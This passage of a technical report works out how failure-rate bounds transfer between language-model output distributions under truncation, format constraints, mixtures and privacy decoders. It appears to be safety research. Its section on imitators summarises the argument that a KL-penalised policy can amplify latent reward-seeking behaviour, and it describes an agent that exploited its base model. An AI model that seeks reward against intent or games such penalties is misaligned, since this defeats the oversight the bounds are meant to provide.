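*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives an example in which sampling at temperature 0.7 produced no harmful responses, but sampling at 1.0 with the same model and prompt produced four. The result at 0.7 supports an upper limit on the failure rate only at that temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 can make a token with a base probability of one in a million up to about 370 times as likely at a single step.

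The paper calculates such limits with Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard method for estimating a probability from a count. After n responses without a failure, the upper limit of the 99% interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.005^(1/n), or roughly 5.3/n. A thousand failure-free responses give a limit of 0.53%. If a new system has a max-divergence of 5 nats from that reference, its limit is 148 times as high, or 78%. Showing that the new system fails at most 1% of the time would take about 79,000 failure-free responses from the reference, and each further nat multiplies this number by 2.7. A reference closer to the system needs fewer responses, but the developer has to run the tests on that reference too.

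As the section on truncation explained, clean tests at top-p 0.95 give no divergence bound for untruncated sampling. Harmful responses found at top-p 0.95, however, are also evidence of danger under untruncated sampling. Suppose a search finds harmful 20-token responses with a total probability of 0.001 at top-p 0.95. Top-p keeps at least 0.95 of the raw probability at each step, so the total raw probability of these responses is at least 0.001 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.00036.

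The reference distribution also depends on the prompt. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) considers a KL penalty computed during training with a guardrail prompt in place. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of κ nats limits the change in the rate of unsafe responses to √(κ/2), which is ten percentage points for κ = 0.02. This limit holds only with the guardrail prompt, so chat without that prompt needs a separate KL bound.

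The KL divergence could be very different with and without the guardrail. For a small change u in the weights, the KL is approximately ½ · uᵀFu, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the response probabilities are to each weight *under the training prompts and guardrail*. A change that hardly affects guarded responses therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if it greatly affects unguarded ones.

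### Converting one budget into another

A developer may have a divergence from an altered reference r but a failure rate for the raw model p. The two can still be combined, after a conversion. For every response y that q can produce,

ln( q(y)/p(y) ) = ln( q(y)/r(y) ) + ln( r(y)/p(y) )

If q can produce something that r can't, the bounds below are infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the last term is never larger than D∞(r‖p). Averaging over responses drawn from q gives

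KL(q‖p) ≤ KL(q‖r) + D∞(r‖p)

and taking the largest value instead of the average gives

D∞(q‖p) ≤ D∞(q‖r) + D∞(r‖p)

Suppose r is the base model p with top-p sampling at 0.95, and responses have at most 100 tokens. Then D∞(r‖p) is at most 5.1 nats, so a system within 5 nats of r is within 10.1 nats of p. If r is instead the grammar-conditional distribution, ln(r/p) equals −ln p(valid) for every valid response, so a system with finite divergence from r has a divergence from p that is larger by exactly −ln p(valid).

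A bound on the new system's divergence from the base model p does not give a bound on its divergence from the truncated model r. If q = p, the divergence from p is zero, but KL(q‖r) and D∞(q‖r) are infinite whenever r has deleted even one token that p can produce, however small D∞(r‖p) is.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove the same point for KL with a coin flip. The base policy and the new policy both produce heads with the same small probability. The trusted policy is the base policy truncated to its likelier outcome, so it never produces heads. The new policy's KL from the base is zero and the trusted policy's KL from the base is tiny, but the new policy's KL from the trusted one is infinite.

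A KL can't replace the D∞ term in the KL conversion either. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, illustrates this with a series of bell curves, each shifted from the last by the same distance. If each curve is 0.5 nats from the one before, the curve after ten shifts is 50 nats from the first, not 5. A developer who sets a KL budget for each release against the previous one therefore can't add up the budgets to limit the total drift. Max-divergence budgets do add up, so after ten releases at 0.5 nats each, the latest is at most 5 nats from the original.

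### The four candidates compared

| Reference | When the divergence is finite | What the divergence leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw base model | Always, given a length limit | Nothing |
| Base model, deployed settings | If it can produce everything the system can | The effect of its own settings |
| Base model, system's kept sets | Always, given a length limit | The base probability of the tokens the system dropped |
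| Base model, required format | If the system never produces an invalid response | The cost of the format, −ln p(valid) |

The "always" entries assume that rounding creates no zeros.

The strongest argument for using the raw base model as the reference is that one set of tests on it can support a bound for every later system. This works at any temperature and with any truncation rule or grammar, because no decoding setting can make the divergence infinite. But the developer has to test a distribution that no user sees, and the divergence grows quickly with output length. In Khanbayov and Kurban's measurements, truncation alone accounted for at least 17 nats over 1,024 tokens.

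Existing evidence usually concerns the deployed base model, since its users have been reporting failures and its evaluations probably used the same settings. But if a new model has its own top-p cutoff, it will almost certainly allow some token that the deployed model excludes at some prefix, which makes the divergence infinite. This reference suits changes that only remove options, such as lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.90 on the same weights, or returning the best of several responses from the deployed model. It is also fragile, because a software update that reorders the sampling steps creates a different reference.

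Restricting the base model to the system's kept sets makes the divergence finite, but the reference now changes whenever the system does. In the extreme case, greedy decoding, the system keeps one token per step, so the restricted base model has to choose the same token and the divergence is zero however much training has changed the policy. A developer can measure this reference's failure rate by letting the base model choose among the tokens that the system keeps, but with greedy decoding this amounts to testing the new system, so the budget adds no information. The reference is more useful in training, where its fixed support keeps the penalty finite. In a safety argument, the divergence should be added to the missing term, the average of Σ_t −ln p(S_t) over the system's responses, to give KL(q‖p).

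Conditioning the reference on the format separates the divergence that the format makes unavoidable from the divergence that the system adds. Any system that always produces valid output has a KL divergence of at least −ln p(valid) from the raw model, so it seems unfair to count this amount against a particular system. The distortion that token-by-token masking causes still counts, as it should. However, the failure rate among valid responses can be up to 1/p(valid) times the raw failure rate. The developer has to measure it on valid responses, and sampling these correctly takes a lot of compute when the model rarely produces them.

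### One system, four references

Consider a customer-service system that must answer with one of four codes: refund, replace, close or escalate. Closing the customer's account is the failure. Each code is one token, and any other reply counts as prose. The base model and the new system both use a grammar mask followed by top-p at 0.95.

| Reply | Base, raw | Base, deployed | New system, raw | New system, deployed |
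| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 0.60 | 0.759 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Replace | 0.15 | 0.190 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Close (failure) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Escalate | 0.04 | 0.051 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Prose | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The deployed base model never closes an account because top-p sampling removes the code for that action. Training has made the code more likely, so the new system keeps it and closes accounts 10% of the time.

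| Reference | Its failure rate | KL | Max-divergence | Cap on the new system's failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw base model | 1.00% | 0.531 | 2.303 | 10% |
| Base model, deployed settings | 0 | infinite | infinite | none |
| Base model, system's kept set | 1.32% | 0.257 | 2.028 | 10% |
| Base model, valid replies only | 1.25% | 0.308 | 2.079 | 10% |

Divergences are in nats, and the cap on the failure rate is calculated from the max-divergence. All three references with finite divergence give the same cap, which equals the actual failure rate because the failure is the reply whose probability rose by the largest factor. Choosing a reference with a smaller divergence did not lower the cap, because that reference's higher failure rate exactly offset the reduction.

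Combining a divergence from one reference with a failure rate from another gives wrong answers. The raw model's 1% failure rate gives an invalid cap of 7.6% when combined with the max-divergence from the kept-set reference, and 8% with that from the format reference. The new system exceeds both. Combining any finite divergence with the deployed base model's record of no failures is worse still, since it gives a cap of zero. The infinite divergence is a correct warning in this example, because no amount of testing on the deployed base model could have revealed a closed account.

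### Two objections to the raw reference

Truncation moves the tail's probability onto the responses that remain, and divergence from the raw model accounts for this increase. Using the raw model as the reference also appears to count mistakes that users will not see, if the raw tail is mostly model error, as the desmoothing account holds. Suppose the kept mass is 0.96 at each of 100 steps, and a harmful response uses only kept tokens. Truncation makes that response 59 times as likely. The divergence from the raw model is ln 59, or 4.1 nats, which is exactly enough for the bound to cover the increase.

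The objection is right about efficiency. In that example, fewer than 2% of raw responses avoid the tail, so most of the testing covers text unlike anything the deployed system writes. If the failures come mostly from the tail, the raw failure rate will also be needlessly pessimistic. Both are reasons to test a truncated model and use it as the reference for the divergence budget, but the divergence is then infinite for any system that keeps a token the tested model dropped.

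Format constraints seem to make the case against a raw reference much stronger. In Nie and colleagues' bracket experiment, p(valid) was about 10⁻⁷, so the format alone uses up 16 nats of the divergence budget. If the raw model fails once in a million responses, multiplying that rate by ten million gives a cap above 1, which places no limit on the failure probability.

The raw tests provide no evidence here about the failure rate among valid responses. A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ is ten times the total probability of all valid responses, so every valid response could be a failure without raising the raw failure rate above one in a million. Switching to the format reference removes the 16 nats but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Suppose the system samples exactly from the format-conditional distribution and the developer wants to cap the failure rate at 1% with 99% confidence. That takes about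 530 valid responses with no failures. Rejection sampling needs ten million attempts for each, or 5.3 billion in all. With the raw reference, the developer needs the same number of raw responses, also with no failures. The format reference saves computation only if there is a faster way to sample from it accurately.

The better remedy is usually to describe the format in the prompt, so that most raw responses are valid, and run the tests again.

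Raw sampling with the deployment prompt and a length limit is therefore a sensible default for a developer who can still choose what to test. The format reference is worth the extra work when valid responses remain rare. The deployed settings work well as the reference for changes that only narrow the output. The kept-set reference is suitable for training but not for a safety argument.

### Quantilizers and the distribution people trust

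Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an agent that takes a random action from the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution γ, such as the actions a human might take. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of the proposal, reports that choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much expected harm as sampling from γ, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much.

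A quantilizer is a truncated sampler that keeps the highest-scoring actions instead of the most probable ones. If it keeps the top fraction f of γ's probability mass and there are no ties at the cutoff, its KL and max-divergence from γ are both ln(1/f), which is 2.3 nats for the top 10% and 4.6 nats for the top 1%.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result for actions outside γ's support. A strategy that ever takes an action with zero probability under γ has infinite max-divergence from γ. There is no limit to how badly it might do, because experience with γ contains no information about that action's cost.

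The guarantee also depends on what people measured under γ. Suppose the score leaves out some effects, and under γ these do at most k units of net harm on average. If the omitted effects are never beneficial, the quantilizer loses at most k/f through them. If they can also bring benefits of up to c, the limit rises to

k/f + (1 − f) · c/f

because benefits may have been cancelling out serious harms in the average. With k = c = 1 and f = 0.01, the limit is 199 instead of 100, and if c has no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. A failure *rate* avoids this problem, since successes can't cancel failures.

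Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using human play as γ. In all three games, they beat agents that maximized the flawed score. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one game, at f = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the agents had only samples of human play and learned an approximation of the target distribution.

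For a language model, somebody still has to choose γ. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests prompting a model to describe how a good person would carry out the task, sampling many answers and returning the best. According to the post, the model may instead imitate someone who only believes themselves to be good. Asking for an "extremely capable" person makes the answers more useful but bad outcomes more likely. In this report's terms, the new prompt creates a new reference distribution, so tests with the old prompt no longer apply. If the sampler draws its candidates with top-p, γ is the truncated model, and a bound relative to the raw model also needs the conversion term.

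The budget should also cover the whole response rather than each token separately. MIRI says that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Two independent choices from the top eighth can make a pair of actions up to 64 times as likely, while a single choice from the top eighth of pairs can make it at most eight times as likely. Choosing from the top eighth at every token would allow the response's probability to grow by a factor of up to 8 with each token.

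### When the base model only imitates the trusted distribution

Cohen and colleagues argue that people who trust a base model because it learned from humans, as many do, confuse two references, the base model and the trusted human. Training a predictor keeps KL(trusted‖base) small, but the base model may still give some probability to actions that a trusted human would never take. A policy can then amplify those actions at a modest KL from the base, as in the coin example.

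An ideal Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts human behaviour, a slightly longer one makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts unrestrained reward-seeking. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so more training doesn't reduce this ratio. Once the event occurs, a policy can seek reward in the same way with a KL divergence of only about Δ bits from the imitator. If Δ is 20, the imitator would do this with a probability of at least about one in a million.

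The transfer inequality still holds with the imitator as its reference, but we can't assume that the imitator fails as rarely as the human, or that tests in familiar situations can show that it does. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B's base model. The agent exploited the fact that the base model still gives some probability to simple behaviour, and the results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain as the reference. The exact version requires too much computation, and they had no way to test it.

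### Near access-freeness

For copyright, the choice of reference is unusually clear because, legally, what matters is access to a particular work. Vyas and colleagues call a model "near access-free" if its divergence from a safe model stays within their k-bit limit. The safe model might learn only from carefully licensed data, or only from data older than the work.

The least compute-intensive construction in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* splits the training data in half and trains a model on each half. If every work appears only once, at least one of the two models wasn't trained on it. The combined model gives each response the smaller of the two models' probabilities and then renormalizes. The smaller probabilities sum to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models, so the combined model's max-divergence from either one is at most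 −log₂(1 − TV) bits.

Suppose two models each reproduce a different memorized work half the time and otherwise behave identically. The combined model never reproduces either work, and its max-divergence from each original model is just 1 bit.

Decoding settings can undo part of this protection. Applying top-p at 0.95 to the combined model can add as much as 74 bits to the divergence over 1,000 tokens. That may be acceptable for a long passage that the safe model would reproduce with a probability of 2^(−1,000), but not for a short one. Truncating the two models before combining them is riskier, because the truncated models may have no response in common, which leaves nothing to renormalize.

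Vyas and colleagues also describe a rejection method, which samples from an ordinary model and accepts a response only if its log-ratio to each safe model is at most k. If the method accepts a fraction ν of responses, the guarantee weakens from k to k + log₂(1/ν) bits. Truncating a safe model makes the log-ratio infinite for many responses, and the method rejects all of them. If the tokens that truncation keeps hold 96% of the ordinary model's probability at each step, ν is below 2% for 100-token responses, which adds at least 5.9 bits to the bound.

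*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) uses rejection sampling against a separate guide model to limit the probability of unwanted responses. Its sampler stops after T attempts. The probability of returning a given response is at most T times the probability of drawing and accepting it in one attempt, so retries add at most ln T nats to its log-probability.

The near access-freeness guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, which leaves a gap that directly concerns the reference. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still allow verbatim copying. In one construction, a fixed series of prompts recovers k bits of the training data per query, so at 1 bit per prompt a 1,000-bit passage takes about 1,000 prompts. In another, a single prompt containing only a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, makes the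 model reproduce the work. Cohen accepts that the method may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

He et al. address the risk from individual prompts by reducing the budget at the start when the prompt looks memorized. They measure this by averaging the largest log-ratios between the probabilities that the risky and safe models give to the prompt's tokens. The budget still applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't limit what a user can assemble from many prompts.

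Aloni Cohen instead proposes comparing a user working with the real model to the same user working with a model whose training data excluded the work and everything derived from it. If the user would copy the work with probability at most β using the second model, they should copy it with probability at most κ using the real one. The reference is now a distribution over everything the user produces after any number of prompts, which matches the event a court would care about.

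Other critics question the reference's legal meaning. According to Cohen's survey, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a defendant can't excuse copying a work by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Several critics also doubt that anyone can remove every copy of a work from a large training set. If a copy remains, the safe model may also copy the work often, so a small divergence from that model proves little.

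### Guarantees without a reference

A guarantee can also apply to the new system directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. Given a policy and the world model, the verifier proves or estimates how well the policy meets the specification. This approach doesn't transfer a failure rate from a second distribution, so an infinite divergence can't arise.

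The evidence must still match the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention. This suggests a low failure rate only in the same operating domain, and even there human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

Formally, a policy is a function from past observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, that distribution has to account for the temperature, the truncation rule and any grammar mask, so a proof about greedy decoding doesn't cover the same weights sampled at temperature 1.

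## Finite substitutes: smoothing, mixtures and bounded-by-design decoding

A developer who gets an infinite divergence can replace the measure, replace the reference or redesign the decoder. The new number will be finite, but it may support a much weaker bound on failures, or none. The customer-service example is a useful test of these options. The deployed base model never closes an account and the new system closes 10% of them, so the new system's divergence from it is infinite.

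### Scores for truncated text

Researchers who evaluate generated text ran into this problem early. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a single word of the test text, and truncated models do this constantly. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, pointed out that others sampled from truncated distributions but reported the perplexity of the untruncated ones. They proposed three finite scores:

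- ε-perplexity adds a small constant ε to every token's probability and renormalizes before computing the perplexity.
- The sparsemax score adds the correct word's probability to half the chance that two independent draws from the model differ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. The midpoint gives every output at least half the probability that either distribution does, so the result can't exceed ln 2.

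They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared its next-token distributions with the actual next words. Lower is better in every column except the sparsemax score, where higher is better.

| Decoder | ε-perplexity | Sparsemax score | Jensen–Shannon | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No truncation | 13.3 | 0.683 | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 15.5 | 0.686 | 0.370 | 0.357 |
| Top-k, 50 | 21.9 | 0.683 | 0.364 | 0.373 |
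| Greedy | 512.5 | 0.499 | 0.355 | 0.450 |
| Entmax | 13.2 | 0.694 | 0.373 | 0.346 |

The scores disagree about greedy decoding, which comes first by Jensen–Shannon divergence and last by ε-perplexity.

A model trained with entmax instead of softmax learns to give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. On average, about 2,500 of 50,257 tokens kept a nonzero probability, and people rated the model's stories more engaging than those from top-p. But the zeros are already in the model's raw distribution, before any decoding settings, so even that distribution can't serve as a reference that keeps every divergence finite.

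Smoothing a reference, as ε-perplexity does, is the same as mixing it with the uniform distribution. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and GPT-2's vocabulary, the uniform distribution has a weight of 4.8% at each token position. The transfer inequality then holds for the smoothed reference, but more than 99% of the 100-token responses sampled from that reference contain at least one token drawn uniformly at random. Nobody has measured how often such a distribution fails, and we could infer little about the original reference from the result.

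The divergence also depends on the choice of ε. If the new system always chooses a token that the reference deleted, the log-ratio is 13.8 nats when ε is one in a million and 20.7 nats when ε is one in a billion. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) also object that smoothing has no uniform approximation guarantee and requires someone to pick a constant.

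Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, used a mixture instead. They compare human text P and model text Q with

R = λ · P + (1 − λ) · Q

The mixture R can produce anything that P or Q can, so KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) are both finite. As the mixing weight λ goes from 0 to 1, the two values, after rescaling, trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. A score of 1 means P and Q are identical. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so in practice MAUVE uses a language model to group texts into clusters and compares how often texts from each source fall in each cluster.

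This construction can't serve as a safety budget, because R includes the system under test, Q, with weight 1 − λ. KL(Q‖R) therefore never exceeds ln(1/(1 − λ)). At λ = ½, even a system that fails every time has a KL of at most 0.69 nats.

In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) tested eight GPT-2 systems and found that MAUVE agrees with human judgments more because of its clusters than its curve. Even ordinary KL agreed better with human judgments when computed on clusters. But grouping outputs never raises KL divergence, so the cluster value is only a lower bound on the true value, and a budget requires an upper bound. Clusters also hide differences, since removing every "a", "an" and "the" from human articles barely changed the scores. A harmful response could similarly share a cluster with harmless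 ones.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, asked why truncation improves text although it makes perplexity infinite. They argue that training favours recall, the ability to produce everything people write, while readers care more about precision, the absence of bad output. They compared q, the decoded distribution of a small model, with the distribution of the much larger GPT-J. KL(q‖GPT-J) had a rank correlation with MAUVE of −0.73 to −0.80, so text tended to score better when the divergence was lower. The correlation was only −0.33 to −0.49 for KL(GPT-J‖q), which needed smoothing to stay finite under truncation. KL(q‖GPT-J), which truncation leaves finite, was therefore the better guide to quality, at least for English text from GPT-2-era models and without human raters.

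### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon bounds

By definition, total variation distance bounds every failure event directly, even when the supports differ:

P_q(E) ≤ P_r(E) + TV(q, r)

The cap on the failure rate is the reference's failure rate plus the distance, not their product. If the reference fails once in a million responses and the distance is 0.05, the cap is about 5%, and testing the reference more thoroughly can't bring it below 5%.

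Price and colleagues show how to estimate the distance for whole responses when the KL divergence is infinite, for example between top-k at 20 and top-k at 30. With access to both models' probabilities, the estimate can use the identity

TV(q, r) = the average, over responses y drawn from q, of max( 0, 1 − r(y)/q(y) )

A response that r can't produce contributes 1 instead of infinity. Since every term lies between 0 and 1, about 18,000 responses are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That error is too large to establish a failure cap below 1%.

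Serving software adds noise, so repeated queries can return slightly different probabilities. Price and colleagues averaged repeated queries to separate this noise from real differences. Of two pairs of settings for the attention computation that had looked equally noisy, one turned out to run the same code and the other produced different distributions.

Khanbayov and Kurban bound the total variation distance between the text distributions that two truncation rules produce on the same model, using only the probability mass each rule keeps. They run both samplers with shared randomness, drawing each token from the wider kept set. If the narrower rule also keeps that token, both samplers emit it. Otherwise the narrower sampler draws again and the two texts separate. The total variation distance can't exceed the probability that the texts ever separate.

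For min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 on grade-school mathematics, this probability was 0.72 over 256 tokens and 0.945 over 1,024, so the bound allows almost any difference in failure rates. Across eight pairs of samplers, however, no actual gap in accuracy exceeded 2.4% of its bound. Guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 over 1,024 tokens would require the two kept masses to agree to about one part in 10,000 at the average step.

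Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a similar bound. If the reference never fails, applying the coin-flip argument to both halves of the average shows that the smallest divergence consistent with a small failure rate a is about 0.35a nats. A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows failures in up to about 2.9% of responses.

### Mixing the base model into the reference

A mixture can restore a multiplicative bound if it leaves out the system under test. Suppose r is a truncated reference, p is the raw base model, and w is a small weight. Let

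m(y) = (1 − w) · r(y) + w · p(y)

for whole responses y. To sample from m, a developer tosses a biased coin once per response and then uses either r or p throughout. Because m(y) is never below w · p(y),

D∞(q‖m) ≤ D∞(q‖p) + ln(1/w)

and the same holds for KL. At w = 0.01 the extra cost is at most 4.6 nats, however long the response is. A system that stays within r's support can do much better, because m(y) is also at least (1 − w) · r(y), so its divergence from m exceeds its divergence from r by at most 0.01 nats.

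Mixing at every token allows a much larger KL divergence, because the 4.6 nats can recur each time the system chooses a token that r deleted, up to 4,605 nats over 1,000 tokens. Suppose the new system samples from the base model's unmodified distribution, and r keeps 0.96 of the base probability at every step. The KL divergence is then at most 4.6 nats against the whole-response mixture, but 0.145 nats per step against the per-token mixture, or 145 nats over 1,000 tokens.

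The bound now uses the mixture's failure rate, (1 − w) · P_r(E) + w · P_p(E), so the developer also needs evidence about the raw model. In the customer-service example, the deployed base model never fails and the raw model fails 1% of the time. With w = 0.01, the mixture fails once in 10,000 responses. The new system closes accounts 1,000 times as often as the mixture, a max-divergence of 6.9 nats, so the bound caps its failure rate at 10%, which is its true rate.

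If the raw model hasn't been tested, its failure rate could be as high as 1 and the mixture's as high as w. The max-divergence bound can multiply the mixture's rate by 1/w, which cancels the small weight and leaves no useful upper bound on the failure rate. A mixture makes the divergence finite, but bounding the failure rate still requires tests of the raw model.

### Setting aside a small probability

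Differential privacy, the field that studies how much a program's output reveals about any one person's data, has long used a bound that tolerates rare infinite ratios. For every event E,

P_q(E) ≤ e^D · P_r(E) + δ

The smallest D that works for a given δ is the approximate max-divergence. With δ = 0 it is the ordinary max-divergence, and with D = 0 the smallest possible δ is the total variation distance. Privacy papers usually write ε for D.

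A very small δ can be enough to make an infinite divergence finite. If the divergence is infinite only because of a harmless synonym that q produces once in a trillion responses, setting δ to one in a trillion is enough. A developer can also measure how often a system's responses fall outside the reference's support. If none of 530 sampled responses contains a token that r deletes, the probability of such a response is below 1% with 99% confidence.

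The bound works much less well for truncation. If r is the truncated base model, the bound on raw sampling from the section on truncation is the case D = 0:

P_p(E) ≤ P_r(E) + δ

Here δ is the probability that raw sampling draws at least one deleted token during the response. If the kept mass m is the same at every step, then δ = 1 − m^T for a response of T tokens.

| Kept mass at each step | δ over 50 tokens | δ over 1,000 tokens |
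| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99996 |
| 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

A larger D doesn't reduce δ, because the responses that contain deleted tokens have total probability δ under p and zero under r, and zero times e^D is still zero. δ equals the total variation distance between raw and truncated sampling, which follows from Khanbayov and Kurban's theorem because truncation never keeps more than the full vocabulary.

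Approximate max-divergence is more useful when every per-token ratio is finite and small. Adding up worst cases assumes that the log-ratio is as large as possible at every step, which is very unlikely in a long response. *SelPE* (2026), a method for generating private structured text, relies on standard "advanced composition" bounds that take advantage of this. If every step's log-ratio lies between −s and s, then over T steps one such bound is

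D = s · √( 2T · ln(1/δ) ) + T · s · (e^s − 1)

For 500 tokens with s = 0.01, the ordinary sum is 5 nats, while D is 1.2 nats with δ at one in a million. If the reference fails once in a million responses, the cap on the new system's failure rate falls from about 150 to 4.4 in a million.

In the customer-service example, closing an account is the only reply that the new system can give and the deployed base model can't. Setting δ to 0.10 covers that reply, and the largest ratio among the other replies is 2.1, or 0.75 nats.

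| Measure | Value | Cap on the new system's failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation from the deployed base model | 0.31 | 31% |
| Jensen–Shannon from the deployed base model | 0.085 nats | 22% |
| Max-divergence from the mixture, w = 0.01 | 6.9 nats | 10% |
| Approximate max-divergence from the deployed base model | 0.75 nats, δ = 0.10 | 10% |

All four caps are valid, whereas KL and max-divergence from the deployed base model gave no cap. The last cap comes entirely from δ. The developer would have to observe that 10% of the new system's replies fall outside the old support, and in this case those replies are the failure.

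### Decoders with a limit built in

A developer can also design the sampler so that its probability ratios are bounded. Most of this work comes from differential privacy, which compares the output distributions with and without one person's data and requires the bound to hold in both directions.

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, mix every next-token distribution with the uniform one, giving the model a weight of λ. No token's probability can then fall below (1 − λ)/|V| or rise above λ + (1 − λ)/|V|. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one bounds the log-ratio between any two such distributions, and over T tokens

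D ≤ T · ln( (1 + (|V| − 1) · λ) / (1 − λ) )

With their vocabulary of 150,000 and λ = 0.7, this is 12.8 nats per token. They tested a model that fills in masked words, and at an average budget of 60 nats per text its perplexity was more than 40% higher than without protection. At 50 nats they call the model unusable. A budget of 60 nats allows an event to become 10²⁶ times as likely, yet they conclude that reasonable privacy is possible with little loss of utility.

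Clipping the logits is another way to bound the divergence. As *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains, raw logits have no upper limit, so neither does the effect of changing the private text. If logits are clipped to a range of width R and sampled at temperature T, changing the private text shifts each token's log-probability by at most 2R/T. For logits between −10 and 10 at temperature 1, the bound is 40 nats. Raising the temperature to 40 lowers it to 1 nat but makes the output almost random.

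*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024) reduces the effect of each private document by averaging. Its method runs the model on a batch of prompts, each containing a different document, clips the logits and samples the next token from their average. In a batch of a hundred, one document can move the average only slightly, but each new token takes a hundred runs of the model.

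*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) lessens this drawback by also running the model without any private document and clipping only the difference between the private and public logits. These differences vary about ten times less than the logits themselves, because the public run already captures grammar and general knowledge. Clipping them to ±1 distorts the text very little, whereas clipping whole logits with similarly little distortion takes a limit of about 8.

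*InvisibleInk* also gives a way to truncate safely. Choosing the top k tokens from the private logits makes the privacy loss infinite, because removing one document can push a token out of the kept set. Choosing them from the public logits is safe but can exclude words that are common only in the private data. *InvisibleInk* starts from the public top k and lowers the cutoff by 2C/B, where C is the clipping limit and B is the number of private documents in the batch. One clipped document can't shift a token's logit by more than this, so the wider set contains every token that any single document could have put in the top k. This adds only about ten tokens. The set doesn't depend on the private data, so removing a document never changes the support.

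Vinod and colleagues generated hospital discharge summaries with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At D = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *InvisibleInk* reached MAUVE scores of about 71–74% with 8–16 model runs per token. The earlier averaging method needed 64–128 runs to reach 70–72%. Text generated without private documents scored 68.6%. With seven documents per batch, *InvisibleInk* scored 72.0% at D = 10 but only 66.9% at D = 1. The private documents therefore didn't improve the score under the stricter limit.

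Other methods mix private predictions with those of a public model. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) moves each private distribution towards the public one until their Rényi divergence is within a limit. *DP-Fusion* (2025) similarly mixes predictions made with and without a document's private passages, and *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) mixes predictions made with and without private examples in the prompt.

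Mixing a private model with a public one at a fixed weight doesn't limit how far a token's probability can rise above its public value. If the private model makes some token R times as likely as the public one does, keeping the max-divergence from the public model within b nats requires a private weight of at most (e^b − 1)/(R − 1). For R = 100 and b = 0.01, the weight is about 0.0001, so the mixture is almost identical to the public model. If truncation has removed the token from the public model's distribution, R is infinite and the weight must be zero. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) samples from the public model alone when the two models are too far apart. That check depends on private data, so it needs privacy protection too.

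*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a document was in the private data, and caps the attacker's success rate at 73.1%. Either a total budget of 0.111 nats or a differential-privacy limit of about 1 nat achieves this cap. The 0.111 figure matches the coin-flip inequality for KL with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.5. KL can do almost as well as max-divergence here because the event starts at 50%, but its cap is far looser for one-in-a-million failures. Mixing in private predictions raised next-token accuracy above the public model's 24.4% in every configuration; the ceiling without privacy was 31.0%.

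A privacy guarantee doesn't limit how far the output distribution moves from the public model's. *InvisibleInk* bounds the influence of one document, but if every document in the batch shifts the distribution in the same direction, clipping at ±1 still allows a log-ratio to the public distribution of up to 2 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over 500 tokens. A fault shared by all the private documents can therefore still appear in the output.

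The same clipping could enforce a safety budget if it acted on the difference between the new system's logits and the base model's. With a limit of ±C, each token's log-ratio to the base model would lie between −2C and 2C. A max-divergence of 5 nats over 500 tokens would then require C = 0.005. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁶ would raise this to about 0.018, still too little to change what the model writes in most contexts. A decoder could instead use the 5 nats on one decisive token, making it up to 148 times as likely, and then follow the base model exactly for the rest of the response.
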